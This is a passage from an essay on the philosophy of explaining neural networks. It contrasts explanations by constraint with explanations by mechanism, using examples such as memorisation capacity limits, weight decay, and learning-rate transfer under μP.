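If the derivation has to be short, this defeats the sufficiency claim, which is that someone could derive a network's response to any input from its constraints. The training data is one of those constraints, as a defender could point out, so the theorist does have access to the birthdays. But the theorist would have to search trillions of tokens for a birthday and work out whether this particular model had retained it. For an arbitrary fact, nobody knows how to do that reliably without something close to repeating the training.

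The weaker claims can be stated in very few bits. One sentence is enough to say that a language model whose attention layers mask later tokens cannot use them to predict earlier ones. A scaling law for data has three numbers. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the gap between them, seven numbers describe the whole table, and the circle follows from them. Each of these claims is true of an enormous number of models, so the counting argument does not apply to them.

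Researchers who interpret models by inspecting their weights face the same limit. A complete account of everything a model has memorised would run to gigabytes, whether it was derived or found by inspection. This is also a reason to expect that no compact proof will cover every answer a language model gives.

### Constraint and mechanism

Philosophers of science have asked whether something can be explained without citing causes. In *Because Without Cause* (2016), Marc Lange discusses a mother who cannot share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3, and she would have failed however she handed them out. Lange calls this an explanation by constraint. An explanation by mechanism would instead describe the parts of a system and how each acts on the next.

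Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience* (2018), finds explanations in brain science that closely resemble Lange's examples. Neuroscientists sometimes explain a neuron's responses by showing that they encode signals efficiently with limited resources. This accounts for the responses without describing the cells and connections that produce them.

Some limits on language models follow from mathematics as clearly as in the strawberry example. Eight billion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 16 gigabytes. Storing a random 20-digit number for each of eight billion people would take about 66 gigabytes, so the model cannot recite all of them, whatever its architecture and training. Which numbers it gets wrong depends on the training run, and only a causal account could explain that.

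Most derivations about networks are less purely mathematical than this. Weight decay, for example, makes the two weights in a product equal. It is a cause in the ordinary sense, because an engineer can switch it off, and the mathematics describes its effect.

Explanations by constraint and by mechanism often answer different questions, so they do not compete. Morwani and colleagues' theorem explains why each neuron in an addition network settles on a single frequency, while Nanda and colleagues' interpretation explains how one network uses such frequencies to add two numbers. The two kinds of explanation compete when they give different causes for the same effect, as happened with the transfer of learning rates. The derivation explained the transfer by μP's rule. Kosson and colleagues measured the weights during training and found that weight decay was responsible for it during most of the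 run. The algebra behind the rule was correct, but one of its assumptions stopped being true soon after training began, which they could discover only by measuring.
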